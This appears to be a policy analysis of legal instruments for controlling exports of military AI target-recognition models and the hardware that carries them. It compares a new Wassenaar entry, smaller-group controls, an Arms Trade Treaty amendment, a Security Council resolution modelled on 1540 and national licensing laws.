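> This entry covers a trained model, including its numerical weights, if (a) the developer trained or adapted it to tell apart types of equipment on the Munitions List, or to tell armed people from others, in images from a sensor, and (b) it can run without a network connection and report the position of a recognised object at least five times a second. This entry does not cover information that people exchange to find, report or fix faults in a model.

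The number in (b) is only an example. At that rate, a munition diving at 40 metres a second would travel 8 metres between reports, so a much slower model would guide it poorly towards a moving target. The same model runs faster on a better computer, so the full entry would also need to name a reference computer for the test.

B's model meets both conditions because it can tell a tank from a lorry and runs on the munition. Officials could check this by showing it test images, without deciding whether the firm intended it for weapons. The firm would then no longer gain an advantage by selling the same detector to border guards and to C. It could try to avoid the entry by limiting the model to four reports a second and leaving C to remove the limit, so the entry would have to cover models that a buyer can easily restore to full speed.

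Installing the model on an unlisted module might not avoid the control either. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), exporters should not defeat controls by putting a controlled component inside uncontrolled goods. The rule applies if the component is the principal element of the goods and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. To decide whether it is the principal element, officials weigh quantity, value and technological know-how. A custom model may be worth far more than the small computer that carries it, but an exporter could still dispute whether a file is a "component".

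A wildlife-monitoring model that counts elephants from a drone would not need a licence, because it does not meet condition (a). Rangers might also want the model to distinguish armed poachers from farmers. If it could do that on board at the required speed, it would meet both conditions and need a licence. Removing armed people from the entry would spare the rangers this requirement, but would also exempt a model that could be used in a weapon to target soldiers or civilians. The better solution is a simple licence for known park authorities, though it would still take them some time and paperwork.

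Mine clearance is another awkward case. Landmines are on the Munitions List, so a drone that tells one type of mine from another could meet both conditions. An exemption for humanitarian work would help, but it would bring back the questions about the exporter's purpose that the entry was meant to avoid.

An open vision model trained on everyday photographs would not meet condition (a), even if it happened to recognise some tanks. C could still download it and adapt it at home. If a developer published an adapted model for anyone to use, the public-domain exemption would cover later copies. The EU's general software note overrides the individual software entries, so governments would have to change the note as well as add the entry.

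In January 2020, BIS tried a narrower approach by controlling software specially designed to automate the analysis of images taken from the air or space. The control covered only programs with a particular combination of features, including a graphical interface for marking examples of an object and a way to train a neural network to find it. This left most civilian mapping software uncontrolled, but it also meant a developer could avoid the control by leaving out one feature, such as the graphical interface.

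Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, argues that cooperation on technology controls assumes that governments can define the items, control their transfer and know whom to keep them from. A carefully drafted control-list entry addresses only the definition. It would make B's duty clearer, but it would not help customs officers detect a transfer by email or help B predict what D will do with C's munitions.

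### Controls by a smaller group

In September 2024 the United States created a way, outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, to coordinate export controls with allies. Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) explains that the controls apply worldwide, but a new exception lets companies export an item without an individual licence to a country that has an equivalent control on it. According to CSIS, eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) were eligible for the exception for at least some of the 24 technologies covered.

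The exception gives other countries a reason to join. A government that adopts the control must require its exporters to apply for licences, but its firms then get easier access to American technology. For countries outside the exception, BIS by default approves exports to close partners and refuses them to countries such as China and Russia, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*.

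A group for military AI could use the same bargain. Suppose A and B require licences for target-recognition models and for computing modules going into autonomous munitions, but exempt trade with each other and with any country that adopts the same rules. C could join and keep its supply of modules, but would have to license its munitions under the group's rules and report any licences it refused. If C broke the rules, A and B could end its exemption without waiting for a vote in a larger body or proving a treaty breach.

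The bargain works only if the members have something C needs and cannot buy elsewhere. That is plausible for advanced chips and some sensors, but much less so for a model that C's engineers could train themselves. The group would therefore do better to control scarce hardware as well as models, and to bring in states that could replace a member's exports. China, Israel and Türkiye make military drones, so a group without them would lose some buyers to them.

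Smaller groups also have trouble knowing what they need to control. CSIS warns that the licence exception depends on governments knowing accurately which companies work on each technology, and that they could otherwise leave out an important supplier. Companies developing AI models would be harder to identify than those building chipmaking machines, because a capable software team may have no factory and few employees.

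CSIS considers a new organisation impractical for most governments, partly because many national laws depend on the Wassenaar lists. Keeping those lists and adding a short set of common controls would make more sense. The members could share export licence refusals and test results, and invite other states to adopt the controls without joining a formal organisation.

### Changing the Arms Trade Treaty

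The Arms Trade Treaty could make a political promise about AI legally binding. Its parties could agree that a target-recognition model counts as a part or component, or amend the treaty to include software.

An agreed interpretation would be quicker. Article 17 lets the conference of the parties consider how to interpret the treaty, and international law requires a court to take account of any later agreement among the parties about what the treaty means. But a statement that some parties reject would not settle the question for those parties.

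An amendment would be clearer, and no single party could veto it. Under Article 20, a party sends its proposal to the treaty's secretariat, which circulates it at least 180 days before the conference that could consider it. The conference can consider the proposal only if a majority of the parties back doing so within 120 days of its circulation. It can consider amendments only once every three years. It must first seek consensus, but if that fails, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt the amendment.

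Sixty of the treaty's 118 parties would have to support discussing the amendment, and 89 would have to vote to adopt it if all 118 voted. It would take effect 90 days after a majority of the parties had formally accepted it, but only for those that had accepted it. China could vote against the amendment, lose the vote and remain bound only by the existing text. The amendment would not bind states outside the treaty.

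A useful amendment would need to extend the treaty's record-keeping duty to models, weights and updates that change how a weapon selects targets. Counting software as a component would not be enough, because the duty does not cover components.

Monitoring would still depend largely on what governments choose to report. In August 2026 the EU called for better reporting and supported an informal "sounding board" where countries could discuss their difficulties in confidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures* (2026). That could help a small government that lacks staff, but it would do little about a government that deliberately hides a sale.

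The treaty has no automatic sanctions, but if an exporter broke the amended version, other states could cite the rule and demand that it stop, or take the dispute to arbitration if the exporter consented. Some governments might accept an amendment to protect their reputation, or because they already license military software and want their competitors to do the same. B would gain the most if rival suppliers joined, and would have less reason to accept new duties if C's other suppliers stayed outside.

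### A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that sold nuclear technology to several countries. The resolution binds all UN members and forbids them to help *non-state actors* (people or organisations not acting under a state's lawful authority) obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.

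States must also pass and enforce laws against attempts by such groups to make, buy, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons. They must account for and protect the relevant materials, police their borders and maintain export controls with penalties for violations. These duties are much wider than those under an arms embargo, because every government must build a system of control before anyone identifies a suspicious shipment.

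A resolution on military AI could prohibit states from helping armed groups obtain autonomous weapons or AI models made to guide them. It could also require every government to license exports of these items, check end users and punish unauthorised transfers. C would then need an effective licensing system even though it has joined neither Wassenaar nor the Arms Trade Treaty. If D's government knowingly gave C's munitions to the group in E, it would directly violate the resolution.

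Resolution 1540 mainly aims to keep weapons away from non-state actors. A close copy for military AI would still let suppliers sell to governments' armed forces, so it would not stop an arms race between governments. It would address a danger that many rival governments share, which is that cheap guidance software will reach groups that want to attack them.

The Council took a smaller step in this direction with Resolution 2370 of 2017, in which it condemned the flow of weapons, including drones and their components, to groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda. That resolution was easier to agree on because all the permanent members opposed the groups it named. A general ban would also cover armed groups that a permanent member or its partners support, as alleged arms supplies to Sudan's Rapid Support Forces illustrate.

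Defining what to control would also be a problem. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540, treaties already banned chemical and biological weapons and restricted the spread of nuclear weapons, but no comparable treaty covers military AI. A resolution could name target-recognition models adapted for weapons, but a vague ban on "destabilising AI" would leave each government to decide what it had to control.

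A committee of Security Council members, helped by experts, oversees Resolution 1540 and studies the reports that governments submit. It advises states and matches those that need help with countries that can provide it, but it has no inspectors who can enter a factory without permission. The Council could impose sanctions for a breach, although a permanent member could veto them.

When the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, some governments objected that 15 members were making permanent law for almost 200 states. They would have stronger grounds to object to a resolution on AI, because AI has far more civilian uses than nerve gas. A resolution limited to armed groups and models adapted for weapons would be easier to defend. It would bind all UN members without their having to join, but many would need money and training to comply.

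### National laws

A single government can act faster than any of these groups. It can also regulate the trade in components, which a treaty on complete weapons would not cover.

A could require a licence for any unlisted item that an exporter knows, or should know, will go into a weapon that selects its own targets, even if the buyer's country is not under an embargo. A could then stop its module from going to C's factory. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011) sets out the members' common understanding on unlisted items, which covers only embargoed destinations, but members can adopt a wider rule.

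Governments can expand such controls without waiting for consensus, as Japan has done. In April 2024 its trade ministry proposed stronger catch-all controls for conventional weapons and clearer "red flags" to help exporters recognise dangerous sales. The revised rules took effect in October 2025. SIPRI recommends wider military end-use controls for high-risk destinations and users, along with guidance on when a model counts as required technology or specially designed software.

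Licences could also include terms specific to AI. B might allow C to install the model on 500 named munitions, but forbid C to copy the model, train it to recognise people or connect it to another weapon. The licence could require a new assessment before B's firm sent an update that changed the targets or removed the need for an operator. It could also require C to keep logs and let an independent tester examine the installed version.

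B's government could enforce these terms more easily against its own firm than against C. It could fine the firm or refuse its next licence, but it might not be able to enforce the terms in C. The firm should therefore put the terms in the sales contract and make later updates depend on C's compliance. This gives the firm some power over C for as long as C needs the updates.

Export laws could also require companies to investigate their customers. Under a *due diligence* duty, the module's maker would have to identify the final buyer, record warning signs and stop the sale if it could not resolve them. The EU's control on surveillance products refers to an exporter's "due diligence findings", but it does not generally require exporters to trace military AI. The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence does not cover the distribution of export-controlled products once a government has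 authorised the export. A separate duty in export law would fill that gap.

Because dangerous orders would be rare, even a fairly accurate check could flag mostly harmless ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the maker receives 50,000 orders a year, and 50 are secretly for autonomous munitions. A check that catches 80% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 40 dangerous orders and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged order in 26 would be dangerous. A law should therefore start with targeted warning signs, such as a new distributor ordering thousands of modules for an address near a weapons factory, instead of delaying every sale.

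Governments can also list the end users that worry them. In November 2026 the EU tightened dual-use restrictions on 15 Russian organisations and removed another organisation from the list. The Council of the EU said the removed organisation had stopped the conduct that led to its listing and given "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia (The Brussels Times, *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted*, 2026). This is some evidence that losing access to European goods can change a supplier's behaviour, though outsiders cannot easily check the assurances.

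National laws provide penalties, court orders and audits that the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot offer. They also make a careful country risk losing sales, as described in the game of two exporters. Common rules among several suppliers would reduce that risk and make it harder for C to replace A's module with an identical one from elsewhere.

### Objections to wider controls

Companies and researchers can reasonably object that controls on AI models will obstruct useful work. The hacking-tools case shows that this can happen even when governments mean to stop only harmful sales. SIPRI accepts that controlling every transfer of widely used training data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

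Poorer countries also object that export controls could cut off their access to advanced technology. India and Mexico were initially sceptical of the export control groups for this reason, though both later joined some of them. Clinics and farms can use the same image-recognition models as armies, so a broad ban would also block civilian uses, and countries without their own developers would suffer most.

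Supporters of controls can answer by keeping the rules narrow. They can exempt general models and published research, allow people to exchange information about faults, and give trusted civilian users one licence for many shipments. They should also set dates for reviewing each entry on the control list. These measures would reduce the harm, but small firms would still have to pay for advice on whether their products need a licence.

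Another objection is that the stated concern for international security disguises an effort to hold back a rival. The Wassenaar Arrangement describes itself as "not directed against any state or group of states", but the American controls of 2024 restrict exports to China and Russia much more tightly than exports to allies. Some supporters state this aim openly. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) calls on the United States to rally its partners to keep China from obtaining equipment critical to its military ambitions.

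A government may have good security reasons to treat two buyers differently, such as when one is preparing an invasion. But a rule that bans all sales to one country and allows the same sales to an ally with a record of attacking civilians is hard to present as a general effort to prevent destabilising exports. A smaller group would be more convincing if it published what conduct leads it to refuse a sale and applied the same test to its allies.

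SIPRI suggests that members of the export control groups reconsider China's stalled applications to join. Membership might give China more reason to follow common control lists, and it would bring a major maker of drones and components into the groups. But it would also give China a veto in Wassenaar, so another powerful state could block members' decisions.

The most immediate danger for a government acting alone is retaliation, such as China's use of its controls on critical minerals. A small country that withheld AI components could lose supplies worth far more than the sales it stopped.

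SIPRI warns that China may continue to use its export controls for pressure even if other states stop doing so. Governments can lower the risk of retaliation by explaining the technical reason for a control, giving companies notice and refusing to trade the control away for unrelated concessions. Acting together spreads the effects of retaliation among partners, but it will not reassure a target that believes the group has formed against it. Partners should therefore agree beforehand how they would replace supplies that the target might cut off.

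### The five instruments compared

If A and B want to restrain C soon, they should first change their own laws and coordinate those changes with other suppliers. Wider instruments would help bring in states unwilling to follow A and B's lead, but they would take longer and might fail.

| Instrument | What it would cover | Who can adopt it | Whom it binds | Monitoring | Response to a breach | Why an exporter would join |
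|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wassenaar entry | Described models, software or components | All 42 members, by consensus | Members politically; firms through national law | Reports on some sales and refusals | Political pressure; national penalties for firms | Common rules for competitors |
| Smaller-group controls | Models and scarce hardware that members choose | The participating governments | Members by agreement; firms through national law | Shared refusals, tests and company data | Loss of licence exemptions | Easier access to members' technology |
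| Arms Trade Treaty change | Models and updates, if the text includes them | Parties by interpretation, or by a three-quarters vote on an amendment | Parties that accept the amendment; an interpretation has less certain force | Government records and reports | Legal claims, with no automatic sanctions | Reputation and equal duties for other parties |
| Resolution like 1540 | Transfers to armed groups, and national control systems | The Security Council, without a veto | All UN members | National reports and a committee | Possible Council sanctions | No choice, but help with new controls may be available |
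| National laws | Unlisted components, AI licence terms and checks on buyers | One government or parliament | Firms and transactions within its legal reach | Audits, subpoenas and company records | Fines, prosecution or refusal of licences | Security at home, and continued access to partners' technology |
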